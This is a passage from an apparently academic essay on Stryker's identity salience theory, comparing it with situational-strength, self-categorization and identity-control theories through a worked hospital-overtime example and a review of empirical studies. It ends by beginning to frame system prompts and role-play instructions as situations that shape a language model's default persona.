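The worked example can account for this by treating the choice of situation as an earlier occasion with its own admission weights. This requires information about both occasions and about what the person knew when she made the choice. For example, someone who joins a club for the tennis and then finds that every evening is a fundraising dinner didn't choose the dinners because of her salience hierarchy.

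### What closed settings do to the hierarchy

The model also keeps the salience weights fixed. This is reasonable over an afternoon but less so over a year in a barracks or prison, because Stryker traced salience to social ties, and a long stay in a closed setting breaks some ties and creates others.

Serpe and Stryker studied a milder version of this among 320 first-year college students, who filled in questionnaires three times during their first semester. The questions covered six identities: student, athletic or recreational, extracurricular, personal involvements, dating and family. In summarizing their 1987 article on these students, they report that the organization of the students' identities stayed the same if the students could rebuild the kinds of relationships they had before college. The less they managed to do this, the more the salience of the affected identities fell.

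A loss of salience may outlast the separation that caused it. Suppose Ann takes a job far from her children for a year and her parent weight falls from 5 to 3. When she comes home, her free afternoons are as open as before, but her chance of acting as a parent on one of them is now 3 ÷ 8, or about 38%, down from 50%.

Their 1993 article complicates this. It covers students whose family identity was highly salient but hard to act on because their families were far away. Students with strong family ties before college were much more likely to form similarly close new relationships. So an identity that people cannot act on may still guide which ties they form next. Another possible explanation is that people who are good at close relationships tend to have both close families and close friends. A single semester is also too short to tell whether the new ties replaced the family identity or sustained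 it until the next visit home.

These two results fit together if the outcome depends on whether people can find substitutes. A student can look for a new swim team or a motherly landlady. A prisoner is much less likely to find anyone who will treat him as a carpenter or a coach, so his identities should lose salience faster if Stryker is right about ties.

The prisoners in Asencio and Burke's study took on the label "criminal", but this doesn't show where it stood in their salience hierarchies or whether they would have acted on it in an open situation. A man may come to believe he is a criminal and still tell a stranger on a train about his daughter first. Asencio's *Familiarity, legitimation, and frequency* (2011) is also about the criminal identity in a total institution, a place such as a prison where people live entirely under one authority. Both papers deal with how the perceived views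 of others influence the way people see themselves, not with how people's identities are ranked.

The two kinds of change can occur separately. Stets and Serpe report a study by Burke and Cast of newly married couples who had their first child. Over a year, the husbands came to see themselves as somewhat more masculine and the wives as somewhat more feminine. What it meant to them to be a man or a woman had shifted, but we can't infer from this whether those identities became more or less salient than, say, their identities as workers.

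A label may nonetheless affect later choices through other people. Stets and Serpe suggest, as a question for research, that a stigmatized identity can become a "master status" that shapes how others interpret everything else about the person. If they are right, a former prisoner may face a closed situation at every job interview because employers treat him as a criminal, even though he wants to act as a carpenter and that identity may rank first in his own hierarchy.

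Being forced into a role doesn't necessarily make it more salient, either. In a later extension of his theory, which Stets and Serpe summarize, Stryker proposed that good feelings about an identity lead people to form more ties through it and so raise its salience, while bad feelings do the reverse. Hating the army should therefore make a conscript's soldier identity less salient. But he can't drop his ties to the other soldiers until his service ends, and those ties should keep the identity salient. The theory doesn't determine which effect is larger, and that may depend on whether he has good friends in his unit.

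Stets and Serpe also say that the meaning of an identity should change more easily when the identity is less salient, because people act on it less often and fewer relationships depend on it. If the rank of less salient identities also changes more easily, closed settings should mostly rearrange the lower part of the hierarchy. That seems doubtful for prisons, which separate people from their families as thoroughly as from their hobbies.

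Settings that have long been closed are therefore a bad place to test whether salience predicts behavior. After twenty years in uniform, a sergeant may rank "soldier" first, and he also behaves as a soldier all day. The correlation could be nearly perfect even if his ranking caused none of the behavior, because two decades of required behavior may have produced the ranking. A researcher would learn more by measuring his hierarchy before he enlisted, or by watching what he does on a Sunday off and in the first months after he retires.

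## How three related theories divide the work between person and situation

Other researchers asked when people's own characteristics guide their behavior and when the situation does. The personality psychologist Walter Mischel asked this about traits such as conscientiousness. Henri Tajfel and John Turner asked when people see themselves as members of a group. Peter Burke asked what people do when others don't see them as they see themselves. A single case helps compare their answers with Stryker's.

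Ruth is a nurse on a surgical ward and a member of the hospital workers' union. The hospital plans to cut the night staff from four nurses to three, and the union has asked its members to refuse overtime until management drops the plan. At the end of Ruth's shift, the ward manager asks her to stay four more hours because a colleague is ill. She has a reason to stay as a nurse and a reason to go home as a union member.

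Suppose Ruth's contract lets her refuse the request and the union does not punish members who agree to it. This is an open situation, and Stryker's theory predicts that she will probably act on whichever identity ranks higher, nurse or union member. If she met most of her friends through the union, her union identity may well rank higher. But if a patient's heart stops while she is putting on her coat, she and her colleagues have almost no choice but to act as nurses, whatever they think of the union.

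### Strong and weak situations

Mischel used two examples to distinguish "strong" situations from "weak" ones, both retold in *The Strong Situation Hypothesis* (Cooper and Withey, 2009). A traffic light is a strong situation because its color predicts what drivers do better than their personalities do. The Thematic Apperception Test, in which people make up stories about ambiguous pictures, is a weak one because the stories depend more on the storyteller than on the picture. *Dissecting Situational Strength* (Dalal, Meyer and colleagues, 2012) adds that a yellow light is fairly weak, because cautious drivers stop and daring ones speed up.

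According to Dalal and colleagues, Mischel listed four conditions for a strong situation: everyone notices the cues and reads them the same way, people can tell from the cues what to do, they have enough incentive to do it, and they have learned the necessary skills. A cardiac arrest meets all four conditions for the nurses on Ruth's ward, who have practiced the drill many times. A patient's visiting brother hears the same alarm but hasn't had the training, so his response probably depends much more on his temperament.

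Researchers later measured strength in many ways, including how much autonomy a job offers and how much feedback people get. Meyer, Dalal and Hermida, in *A Review and synthesis of situational strength in the organizational sciences*, sorted these measures into four facets, which apply to Ruth's case as follows:

| Facet | Meaning | Ruth's overtime request |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | How available and easy to understand the cues about her duties are | High, because the manager and the union have both said plainly what they want |
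| Consistency | How well the cues agree with one another | Low, because the manager and the union want opposite things |
| Constraints | How far outside forces limit her freedom to decide | Low, because her contract lets her refuse |
| Consequences | How much her decision matters for anyone it affects | Fairly high, because patients may come to harm on a short-staffed ward |

Dalal and colleagues recommend an overall score for predicting behavior and separate facets for understanding why people behave as they do. An overall score would put Ruth's request somewhere in the middle and hide that she has two clear instructions that conflict.

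The consequences facet includes harm to anyone, whereas openness depends on what Ruth herself could lose. A patient might fall because nobody was there to help him to the bathroom, but that risk narrows Ruth's choice only if she would blame herself or others would blame her.

Conflicting demands also raise a problem for the definition of an open situation. Suppose the manager would discipline Ruth for leaving and the union would expel her for staying. She can't act on either identity without an unacceptable penalty, so by definition the situation is not open. But she has to either leave or stay, and if the penalties are about equally bad, her salience hierarchy should still predict which she does. (In the formula for Ann and Bob, lowering all the admission weights by the same proportion doesn't change the result.) Whether a salience hierarchy predicts behavior therefore depends more on the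 difference between the penalties for acting on each identity than on how severe they are.

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2017), in *Situational Strength Cues from Social Sources at Work*, surveyed 363 full-time employees twice, two weeks apart, about cues from coworkers, immediate supervisors and top management. They expected people close to the employee to matter more than top management, and found this for one of the two facets of situational strength they studied. Top management seemed to influence employees through coworkers and supervisors. If hospitals are similar, a letter about overtime from the chief executive would affect Ruth mainly through how the ward manager and the other nurses interpreted it. However, the survey measured employees' impressions of their jobs, not their behavior.

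### Why a strong situation should weaken correlations

Mischel's argument can also be put in statistical terms. In *Restricted Variance Interaction Effects*, Cortina, Koehler and colleagues (2019) describe a general pattern in which a change in one variable makes some values of another less plausible. The second variable then varies less, which affects how it relates to other variables. In a strong situation, people's behavior is the variable that varies less.

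Suppose 200 nurses belong to the union, and half of them rank the union identity above the nurse identity. When the manager asks for overtime on a quiet evening, 70% of the nurses who rank the union higher refuse, compared with 30% of the others. The correlation between ranking and refusal is 0.40. When a patient's heart stops, 2% of the nurses who rank the union higher leave, compared with 1% of the others, and the correlation drops to about 0.04. Nearly everyone stays, so there is almost no difference in behavior for the ranking to explain.

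Less variation does not always mean a weaker correlation, however. Suppose the nurses volunteer for different amounts of overtime, and a pay cut leads each of them to halve her hours. The spread halves, but the correlation between hours and ranking stays the same. It falls only if the differences related to ranking shrink by a larger proportion than the other differences do. Measurement error is one possible cause. If the ward's records are off by an hour or so in either direction, those errors make up a larger share of the recorded variation once the real differences are small.

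Researchers also have to check whether behavior varies less in strong situations. In their meta-analysis, *Situational Strength Interactions*, Keeler, Kong and colleagues (2019) found that for the most part it varies hardly any less.

Schmitt, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2013), in *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model*, compare strong situations to test questions that are too easy or too hard. If all the students get a question right, or all get it wrong, the teacher learns nothing about who knows more. Schmitt and colleagues also suggest that there are "strong persons", who behave much the same in every situation. An example would be a nurse who would never break an overtime ban, even during a cardiac arrest, much like Ann when her parent weight was 100.

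### Acts, roles and traits

Strength and openness often go together, but strength is about what people do, while openness is about which identity they act on. Cortina, Köhler and colleagues (2022), in *Situation Strength as a Basis for Interactions in Psychological Models*, give weddings and funerals as examples of strong situations. Yet at the funeral, the mourner whose colleague was also his cousin still had a choice of roles.

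A situation can also be closed but weak. When Ruth sits with a frightened patient, she has as little choice of role as the teacher in front of her class, but no protocol specifies whether she should joke or hold his hand. Mischel's theory predicts that her personality will influence what she does, whereas Stryker's predicts little about her behavior here.

The two theories also use different facts about the person. Conscientiousness could lead Ruth to stay with her patients as a nurse or to keep to the overtime ban as a union member, so knowing that she is conscientious doesn't help much in predicting whether she will stay on Thursday. If she stays, her conscientiousness may help predict how carefully she checks the medication charts.

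Even a weak situation doesn't bring out every trait. Judge and Zapata (2015), in *The Person–Situation Debate Revisited*, combine Mischel's idea with trait activation theory, which holds that people show a trait when the situation contains cues relevant to it. An outgoing nurse on an empty ward has plenty of freedom but nobody to talk to. Identity theorists similarly hold that a role requires a role partner, so Ruth can't act as a nurse without a patient.

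### Accessibility and fit

Tajfel and Turner's social identity theory deals mainly with relations between groups. Turner and his colleagues later developed self-categorization theory, which explains how people come to see themselves as group members. Both theories call an identity "salient" when it is currently active. Here, "active" replaces "salient" for this meaning because Stryker uses "salient" differently.

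"Nurse" has a slightly different meaning in these theories too. In Stryker's theory, it is a role with duties toward patients and doctors. In self-categorization theory, it is a group that Ruth belongs to and the accountants don't. Stets and Burke point out that people who act on a group identity tend to think and behave alike, whereas people acting on role identities, such as a nurse and a patient, cooperate by doing different things that fit together.

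In *Social Identity, Self-Categorization, and the Communication of Group Norms*, Hogg and Reid (2006) explain that accessibility and fit determine which group identity becomes active. An identity can be accessible because the person values it and uses it often, or because something in the situation suggests it. Comparative fit is high when the members of a group resemble one another and differ from everyone else present. Normative fit is high when they also behave as people expect members of that group to behave.

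Comparative fit can be put into numbers by dividing the average difference between groups by the average difference within them. Suppose Ruth is in a meeting with three other people and guesses how strongly each of them, herself included, opposes two proposals, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Person | Opposes the staffing cut | Opposes letting assistants hand out medication |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, nurse, union member | 9 | 9 |
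| Liz, cleaner, union member | 8 | 3 |
| Omar, nurse, not in the union | 3 | 8 |
| Paul, accountant, not in the union | 2 | 2 |

While they discuss the staffing cut, the division between union members and the rest has a ratio of 6 (an average difference of 6 between the groups and 1 within them), and the division between nurses and the rest has a ratio of about 0.6. When the conversation turns to medication, the two ratios swap. Ruth should therefore think of herself as a union member during the first discussion and as a nurse during the second, although neither her salience hierarchy nor what she could lose has changed.

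Now suppose Ruth and Liz supported the staffing cut while Omar and Paul opposed it. The division between members and non-members would be just as sharp, but union members would be doing the opposite of what people expect of them, so normative fit would be poor. Hogg and Reid say that when the first category people try doesn't fit, they try other accessible ones until one does.

People also argue over which category applies. The manager may say that everyone at the meeting works for the same patients, which puts her and Ruth in one group, while the union representative may talk about "members and management", which separates them.

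Once an identity is active, the person sees herself less as an individual and more as a typical member of the group. Cargile, in *Self-Categorization Theory*, describes this as becoming interchangeable with the other members in certain respects. What counts as typical depends on which other group the comparison is with. Hogg and Reid note that people picture vegetarians differently when they compare them with vegans than when they compare them with meat eaters. Ruth's union may seem militant next to management but moderate next to a rival union that is on strike, so she could act on the same identity in both cases and behave differently.

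### How far this agrees with Stryker

Long-term accessibility is close to what Stryker meant by salience, since both make a person readier to act on an identity in many situations. But Stryker traced salience to social ties, whereas Hogg and Reid trace accessibility to how much people value an identity and how often they use it. If two nurses value the union equally and think about it equally often, but only one has friends there, Stryker's theory, unlike self-categorization theory, gives a reason to expect that nurse to refuse overtime more often.

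The theories also differ on how much the situation matters when people are free to choose. In Stryker's theory, highly salient identities depend less on cues, but in self-categorization theory even a highly accessible identity has to fit the situation. Stryker's theory therefore suggests that nurses who put the union first on one occasion when they are free to choose will tend to do so on others. Self-categorization theory allows larger changes from one meeting to the next, even if the nurses are just as free to choose each time.

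The theories also differ on why people conform. Hogg and Reid hold that people follow a group's norms because the group is part of how they define themselves, and they contrast this with the view that people follow norms because others might disapprove. Suppose all 200 union nurses refuse overtime. They may refuse because they all see themselves as union members at that moment, although an observer might conclude that the situation is closed and that they fear what their colleagues would say.

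The hospital could find out why nurses refuse overtime by letting them answer requests privately. Many would then agree to stay if they had been afraid of their colleagues, but most would still refuse if they identified with the union. A small drop in refusals would be hard to interpret, because a nurse who answers alone at home also has fewer people around to remind her of the union.

### Burke's identity control model

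Burke's model describes what happens once an identity is active. Stets and Burke present it as a feedback loop with four parts. The standard is what the identity means to the person. The input is how she sees herself in the situation, including how others seem to see her. The comparator registers any difference between the two, and the output is behavior that should reduce it. A thermostat works similarly, running the heating when the room is colder than the set temperature.

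Suppose Ruth sees herself as a devoted nurse, about 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and her colleagues seem to agree, so she has no reason to change anything. Then the manager remarks in front of the whole ward that real nurses don't walk out on their patients, and Ruth feels that people now see her as a 4. She could correct this by staying, or she could reply that the staffing cut is what endangers patients, and then go home. Either might restore the impression that she is devoted, and the model doesn't determine which she will choose.

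If her union identity is active instead, the same remark may make her more stubborn. Suppose that being a union member means to Ruth that she doesn't give in to pressure. The manager has just treated her as someone who can be shamed into staying, so she has more reason to leave than if the manager had just asked her to stay. Stets and Burke give a more general example, a woman who sees herself as strong. If others seem to agree, she goes on as before, but if they seem to think she is weak, she acts more strongly.

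By the same logic, too much praise should also change behavior. If Ruth thinks of herself as reasonable and the union representative introduces her as the most militant nurse in the building, she should become more conciliatory.

This makes the link between identity and behavior hard to find in a survey. The nurses who argue most fiercely may be those whose commitment others have doubted, rather than those who see themselves as most committed. A researcher could find almost no correlation between how nurses see themselves and how they behave, even if every nurse was acting to protect how she sees herself.

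Burke's model mostly complements Stryker's theory, because the salience hierarchy helps explain which identity becomes active and the feedback loop explains what the person does next. Burke's model also explains differences in behavior in closed situations that the salience hierarchy doesn't predict. For example, two nurses at a cardiac arrest both act as nurses, but one sees herself as a leader and the other as a calm assistant. If the doctor ignores them both, the first will probably start giving instructions, while the second may not mind.

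Other people have identities to protect too. If the manager sees herself as in charge, Ruth's refusal threatens that identity, and the manager may become stricter, which gives Ruth more to resist. Stets and Burke say that people can confirm their identities only if they cooperate and agree on who does what. Without that agreement, a quarrel over four hours of overtime could escalate even though each woman only wants the other to see her as she sees herself.

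When resistance fails, people may change what the identity means to them, or leave. Stets and Burke mention a study by Riley and Burke of people who could not negotiate a way of leading a group that matched how they saw themselves as leaders. They became less satisfied with their role and less inclined to stay in the group. A nurse with a job offer from another hospital can resist for longer than one without.

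Since the model can explain both yielding and refusing to yield, a researcher has to measure the standard before the dispute begins, for instance by asking nurses what being a nurse and being a union member mean to them. Otherwise a defender of the model could infer Ruth's standard from her behavior and then use that standard to explain the same behavior.

### If the manager threatens discipline

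The theories differ most clearly over threats. Suppose the manager announces that anyone who refuses overtime will face a disciplinary hearing:

| Theory | Likely effect on refusals |
|---|---|
| Stryker | Fewer refusals, with salience making less difference except among nurses whose union identity is extremely salient |
| Mischel | Fewer refusals and more uniform behavior, unless the union pushes back just as hard |
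| Self-categorization theory | Possibly more refusals, because the threat sharpens the division between members and management |
| Burke | More refusals among nurses who see themselves as people who stand up to pressure, and fewer among the rest |

Hogg and Reid expect a group's norms to guide its members more strongly when the group is under threat, which is another reason to predict more refusals.

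Each of these predictions may be right for a different size of threat. A hearing that ends in a note on file does a nurse little harm but may anger her, so a mild threat could increase refusals. Few nurses could afford to lose their jobs, so a threat of dismissal would probably reduce refusals. A researcher who compared only a ward with no threat and a ward where nurses faced dismissal would find that the threat reduced refusals, and would miss the increase under a mild threat.

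Self-categorization theory would be harder to distinguish from Burke's model, since both allow for resistance. It might help to look at a case where the manager threatens the union as a whole but privately tells Ruth that she respects her for standing firm. This would attack Ruth's group without challenging her view of herself. Self-categorization theory would still predict that Ruth refuses more often than before. Under Burke's model, she would have less reason to, unless being a union member also means to her that management should respect the union.

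## Evidence from studies of people

In most tests of Stryker's theory, researchers have checked whether people with a more salient identity spend more time on it, and have usually found that they do. To test the claim about open and closed situations, they would also have to compare people who have a choice of roles with people who have little or none, and few studies have done anything close to this.

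### Does salience predict behavior at all?

Stryker and Serpe's 1982 study of religious identity was the first test of the theory. It used face-to-face interviews conducted in 1978 with 328 adults from a large Midwestern city. According to Serpe and Stryker, they analyzed the answers with a path model, a set of linked regressions based on an assumed causal order. They assumed that commitment affects salience, which in turn affects how much time people spend on religious activities. People whose relationships depended more on their religion had a more salient religious identity, and people with a more salient religious identity spent more time on religious activities. Both links were statistically significant.

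The study assumed an open situation and did not vary how open it was. That is reasonable for religion, since most American adults can stay home on Sunday. But the 328 people can't all have been equally free. A retired man with a car can go to a prayer meeting on Wednesday evening, while a woman who works night shifts may have to miss it, however high she ranks her religion. If Stryker is right, the ranking should have predicted time spent on religion better for people like him than for people like her. Testing this would have required data on people's other obligations during the week.

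A single interview also can't show what causes what. Serpe's 1987 study gave 320 first-year students questionnaires three times, so he could estimate the effects of commitment and salience on each other. Each affected the other, but commitment had the larger effect. This supports Stryker's decision to put social ties before salience, at least for young people who have just moved and are forming many new ties.

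Serpe's six identities probably differed in how much choice they allowed. Students have to take exams but can choose whether to join a drama club or date. Family is in between, because a student can't stop being a daughter but can decide whether to call home. In their account of the study, however, Serpe and Stryker give one result for all the identities and don't compare the more voluntary ones with the rest. Such a comparison would still have concerned only the first half of the theory, because the 1987 analysis examined how ties and salience affect each other, not what the students did.

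*Identity Salience and Psychological Centrality* examined the same students' behavior. Salience explained the time they spent in a role better than prominence did. Stets and Serpe add that the athletic and extracurricular identities could be both salient and prominent, while the academic identity and the one based on personal involvements could be salient without being prominent. This may be because students drop a sport they don't care about but have to keep up with coursework even if it means little to them. The explanation fits personal involvements less well, since students presumably choose those too.

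The link between ties and salience may also vary by racial or ethnic group. Owens and Serpe studied family identity using a 1993 telephone survey of 2,845 adults in southern California. According to Stets and Serpe, commitment influenced the salience of that identity among Latinos, but among white and African American respondents self-esteem influenced it instead. If so, two people can rank their family identity equally high for different reasons, one because of commitment, as Stryker proposed, and the other because of self-esteem.

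Peter Callero studied a more specific behavior, giving blood. Donors had a more salient donor identity if more of their relationships were based on donating, and salience was in turn related to giving blood. The decision to donate is very open, because people rarely lose anything by staying away.

Nuttbrock and Freudiger's 1991 study of first-time mothers covered acts that differ in openness, although it was not designed to compare them. As Serpe and Stryker report, women with a more salient mother identity did more mothering, gave up more in other parts of their lives, and asked husbands, relatives and friends for less help. A mother has little choice about whether someone feeds the baby, but she has more choice about whether to leave the choir or let her sister babysit. Salience should therefore predict the sacrifices and the refusals of help better than it predicts feeding. Comparing those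 links would be an easy test of Stryker's argument, though an imperfect one, because a woman with no relatives nearby can't ask them for help, however salient her mother identity is.

Serpe and Stryker report on a later panel of 1,365 science students at 48 American universities. Over three years, students with a highly salient scientist identity kept their intention to become scientists, even after the researchers allowed for mentoring, funding and research experience. An intention is an unusually open outcome, because a student can intend to become a scientist without getting into graduate school. The study is therefore better evidence of what students would choose than of the careers they end up with.

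Serpe and Stryker list several more studies that support the basic model, often with different measures of role choice, so one badly worded question can't explain all the results. But religion, blood donation, hobbies and career plans all leave people some freedom, so almost all the evidence comes from situations where researchers would expect salience to matter.

### Choosing between two roles

Morris (2013), in *Identity Salience and Identity Importance in Identity Theory*, studied a choice closer to the one in Stryker's example of a father with a free afternoon. He surveyed 1,362 students at a state university and a nearby junior college, who answered anonymously with handheld clickers. They wrote down the role that mattered most to how they thought of themselves, and then a second role of about equal importance. After answering some questions about each role, they imagined a situation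 in which they could keep only one commitment, such as when a family dinner falls on the night before a test.

Of the 1,330 students whose answers Morris could use for this comparison, 57% chose the role they had written down first. Among those who strongly agreed that this role was very important to them, 62% chose it, compared with 39% of those who merely agreed. So prominence helped predict the choice, but more than a third of the students who felt most strongly about their first role chose the second.

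Morris also tested several predictors together. Each step up the five-point scale for the first role's importance raised the odds of choosing that role by 67%, and each step up for the second role's importance lowered them by 48%. Each step up in the importance of the people connected with the first role raised the odds by 50%. How often students were active in the role made almost no difference. Depth of ties therefore seemed to matter more than their extent, though Morris points out that time spent in a role is a poor measure of how many people someone knows through it.

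Morris surveyed students about an imagined choice rather than running an experiment, and he used that choice as his measure of salience. He could show that prominence and commitment predict which role students say they would choose, but without a separate measure of salience, he could not test whether salience predicts it too.

The survey didn't vary openness either. Its wording let students act on either role but not both, which is a sensible way to describe an open situation. But students could fill in the details, so one might have pictured a short quiz and an ordinary dinner, and another a final exam and a grandmother's eightieth birthday. Someone who had listed "athlete" and "church member" had to think of a different conflict. Some of these situations were surely more open than others, which could be one reason prominence predicted the choice only modestly.

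Another weakness of imagined choices, according to Stets and Serpe, is that people may lack the experience to know what they would do, or may do something different when the time comes. A student who says she would go to the dinner may stay in the library instead.

Stets and Carter observed actual behavior in a laboratory study that Stets and Serpe describe. Participants took a test on which they could cheat, or could keep quiet when they received a higher score than they had earned. Those who saw themselves as more moral were less likely to cheat. Participants were free to be honest or dishonest, but the researchers do not seem to have compared this situation with one in which cheating was harder.

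The result also concerns a different part of identity theory. Being moral is a person identity, not a role, and Stets and Carter measured how moral people thought they were. Two participants could be equally likely to act on their moral identity but have different standards, so that one would report a one-point scoring error and the other would think it too small to report.

Stets and Carter have also written about the norms of a situation, and Stets and Serpe take from this work the idea that the more people see a situation as calling for moral behavior, the more they may act on their moral identity. Moral identity might then predict behavior better or worse. Suppose a university asks students to sign an honor code before a take-home exam. Signing may remind the most scrupulous students of their principles and do nothing for the others, in which case moral identity would predict cheating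 better than without the code. If the university instead puts a supervisor behind every desk, hardly anyone will cheat, and moral identity will predict almost nothing about who does.

Students would probably say in both cases that the university expects honesty. The honor code and the supervisors might therefore get similar scores on a questionnaire about perceived norms, although only the supervisors close the situation.

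### When some people have more discretion

In *Situational Strength as a Moderator of the Relationship Between Organizational Identification*, Collins, Galvin and Meyer (2019) studied organizational identification, the degree to which employees feel at one with their employer. Employees who identified more strongly tended to be more satisfied and to perform better, and these relationships were stronger among employees who had discretion over their own behavior than among those whose behavior was more tightly controlled.

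Of the identity studies discussed here, this one comes closest to the pattern Stryker's argument predicts, but it differs from a test of that argument in several ways. Identifying with an employer is a group identity, and we can't tell from its strength where it ranks relative to being a parent or a union member. Satisfaction is a feeling rather than a choice. Performance is behavior, but a cashier who performs badly is usually still acting as a cashier. The discretion was mostly about how to do the job, so the finding may reflect how people shape a role more than which role they choose.

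The researchers also didn't decide who got discretion. Managers may give more of it to employees they trust, and jobs with a lot of discretion differ from other jobs in many ways. A salesperson who loves the company can bring in twice as many customers as a colleague who doesn't, whereas on an assembly line the speed of the belt limits how much either could produce. This effect of the situation is real, but it would appear even if both employees thought of themselves as workers all day.

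Personality research addresses the wider claim that people's own characteristics affect their behavior less in strong situations. Many psychologists took this claim for granted for decades. Cooper and Withey traced its origins, examined the evidence and concluded that it lacked support, though they did not show that it was false.

The US Army Research Institute published some of the first detailed tests three years later. In them, Dalal and colleagues begin with an earlier meta-analysis that had compared occupations. The correlation between conscientiousness and job performance was 0.09 in very strong occupations, such as nuclear equipment technician or subway operator, and 0.24 in very weak ones, such as curator or poet. Mischel predicted a difference in this direction, but even in the very weak occupations, conscientiousness accounted for only about 6% of the variation in performance.

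Occupations differ in more than situational strength. Nuclear plants probably turn away careless applicants, so their technicians may vary less in conscientiousness than poets do, which would lower the correlation between conscientiousness and performance regardless of the work's situational strength. Excellent subway operators may also be harder to tell from good ones, because both mostly avoid accidents.

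Dalal and colleagues then surveyed 588 full-time workers in many kinds of jobs. They measured situational strength with 28 statements about the job, seven for each of the four facets, and asked about two personality traits, conscientiousness and agreeableness. The outcomes were helpful behavior, such as assisting a supervisor without being asked, and harmful behavior, such as passing confidential information to someone who shouldn't have it. They expected both traits to predict both kinds of behavior less well in strong situations.

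Their regression coefficients allow a rough comparison between jobs that are one standard deviation weaker than average and jobs that are one standard deviation stronger. The numbers give the difference in behavior, in standard deviations, that goes with a difference of one standard deviation in the trait:

| Trait and behavior | Weaker job | Stronger job |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness and helpful behavior | 0.26 | 0.06 |
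| Agreeableness and helpful behavior | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Conscientiousness and harmful behavior | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| Agreeableness and harmful behavior | −0.31 | −0.63 |

Helpful behavior followed the prediction, but harmful behavior showed the opposite pattern, and the effect was larger. In the stronger jobs, careless and disagreeable employees reported far more harmful behavior than their colleagues did. The differences were smaller in the weaker jobs.

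Dalal and colleagues suggest that psychological reactance, the urge to resist when someone restricts one's freedom, may be part of the explanation. A conscientious clerk whose manager times her breaks may put up with it, while a less conscientious one may take longer breaks out of spite. The facet that measured constraints showed the largest reversal for both traits, which is consistent with this explanation. If identities work the same way, tight control could make salience matter more for some acts. A nurse with a salient union identity might follow the overtime rules but ignore every request that the rules don't cover.

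There are also reasons to doubt the reversal. The same people described their personalities, jobs and behavior, and most employees would be reluctant to admit leaking secrets. People who reported more harmful behavior also reported slightly more helpful behavior (a correlation of 0.17), which is odd and may mean that some respondents chose high numbers throughout. Those respondents would seem to work in very strong situations and behave badly in them.

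The survey also shows the risk of measuring a situation by asking people how free they are. More conscientious employees described their duties as clearer (a correlation of 0.23) and their jobs as less constrained (−0.18). They may have found better jobs, their supervisors may have trusted them more, or they may have noticed instructions that others overlooked. In each case, the measure of the situation partly reflects the person.

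### Do people behave more alike in strong situations?

The best evidence that situations can make people behave alike comes from *Revisiting situational strength* (Li, Balliet and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered meta-analysis covering 301 effects and 25,670 people. All the studies used social dilemmas, games in which each player does best by being selfish but the group does best if everyone cooperates.

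For example, four players each receive $10 and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. A player gets back only 50 cents for each dollar they put in, so a selfish player contributes nothing. But if all four contribute everything, each goes home with $20 instead of $10. Players in such games usually differ a lot in how much they give, so the games are useful for studying what reduces those differences.

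Li and colleagues classified conditions as strong or weak on theoretical grounds and checked the classification against people's ratings of their strength. Behavior varied less in the strong conditions. In a further analysis of 138 specific conditions from 41 studies, behavior varied less in the conditions that people rated as stronger.

This result is more convincing than a survey because the researchers could compare what people did under different experimental conditions instead of relying on what employees remembered about their jobs. By contrast, the 2019 meta-analysis by Keeler, Kong and colleagues found hardly any reduction in variation. The newer result concerns one kind of behavior in one kind of game, so it shows that strong situations can restrict variation but not that they usually do. Offices are less controlled than laboratory games, and people may follow the rules there less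 consistently over time.

Stryker's argument also depends on salience predicting behavior less well, but less variation doesn't imply this, as the example of the nurses' pay cut showed. The correlation can rise even when variation falls. Suppose contributions to the pot have a variance of 10 when the instructions are vague. Differences in how salient the players' identities as group members are account for 4 of this, and moods, guesses and misunderstandings account for the other 6. The correlation between salience and contributions is then about 0.63.

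Now the experimenter explains clearly what the group expects, and the variance drops to 5. If the explanation mainly removes misunderstandings, salience might still account for 3 of the 5, and the correlation would rise to about 0.77. If the explanation mainly leads players with less salient identities to contribute like everyone else, salience might account for only 0.5 of the 5, and the correlation would fall to about 0.32. The variance is the same in both cases, so only a study that measured the players' identities could distinguish them. The meta-analysis examined variation in cooperation, not what predicts it.

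A player can give $10 to a common pot as a loyal group member, as a Christian, or as someone who wants the experimenter to think well of her, so the contribution is not necessarily a role choice.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have measured people's salience hierarchies and then compared how well these predict role choice in situations that differ in openness. Researchers could make this comparison by modifying Morris's survey. They would measure students' salience hierarchies a few weeks in advance, using the questions about what the students would tell a new acquaintance. Later, all the students would face the same conflict between a family dinner and studying for a test. A random half would learn that the test doesn't count toward their grade, and the other half that anyone who fails it has to repeat the course. This would let the researchers set the level of openness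 themselves instead of asking the students how free they felt.

The example of Ann and Bob gives an idea of how many people such a study needs. Suppose half the participants have Ann's salience weights and half have Bob's, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a change in the gap between the groups at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 180 participants to distinguish the free afternoon, where the groups differ by 30 percentage points, from the work meeting, where they differ by 2. They would need nearly 800 to distinguish the free afternoon from a situation with an admission weight of 0.2, where the groups differ by 14 points. The true numbers would be higher, because real people don't fall into two types and questionnaires contain errors. But Morris surveyed 1,362 students, so sample size is probably not what has held researchers back.

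They would also have to decide beforehand whether to compare percentage points or ratios. Morris reported odds ratios, and the odds ratio between Ann and Bob falls only from 4 on the free afternoon to about 2.5 in the meeting.

Asking people about an imagined dinner doesn't observe their behavior, and one choice per person is a poor measure of a tendency that covers many occasions. Researchers could instead message students several times a day for a month, asking what they were doing and in which role. If the month included exam week, the same students would pass through more and less open periods, and the exam timetable would determine when these fell, regardless of anyone's salience hierarchy. However, exam week also makes people tired and anxious, which could affect their choices too.

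Measuring what people stand to lose would also help. Stryker, Serpe and Hunt have studied how much a person's networks share members. Stets and Serpe explain that when two networks share members, losing a position in one threatens relationships in the other. A man whose manager also leads his church risks more by missing a work deadline than a man who knows his manager only from work. Stryker and his colleagues used this overlap to explain commitment, but it could also indicate how closed a situation is for a particular person.

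Evidence is also missing on people with extremely salient identities. They should sometimes act on those identities even in closed situations, as Ann did when her parent weight was 100. A sample of ordinary students may contain too few such people to check this, so researchers might have to look for them among missionaries or political activists. They would have to select participants by questionnaire, because if they chose people already known for raising their cause at every dinner and staff meeting, the result would follow from how they chose the sample.

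## System prompts and role-play instructions as situations

An airline can put a chatbot to work as Clara, and a customer can ask Clara to talk like a ship's captain. Stryker's argument about people suggests when the default persona should still affect the replies. Adapted to language models, it has four premises:

1. Training gives a model a default persona, and different models have somewhat different ones.
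2. A system prompt or role-play instruction names another role and narrows the range of replies that fit.
3. Models mostly give replies that fit their instructions.
4. Among the replies that fit, a model tends to give the one that suits its default persona.

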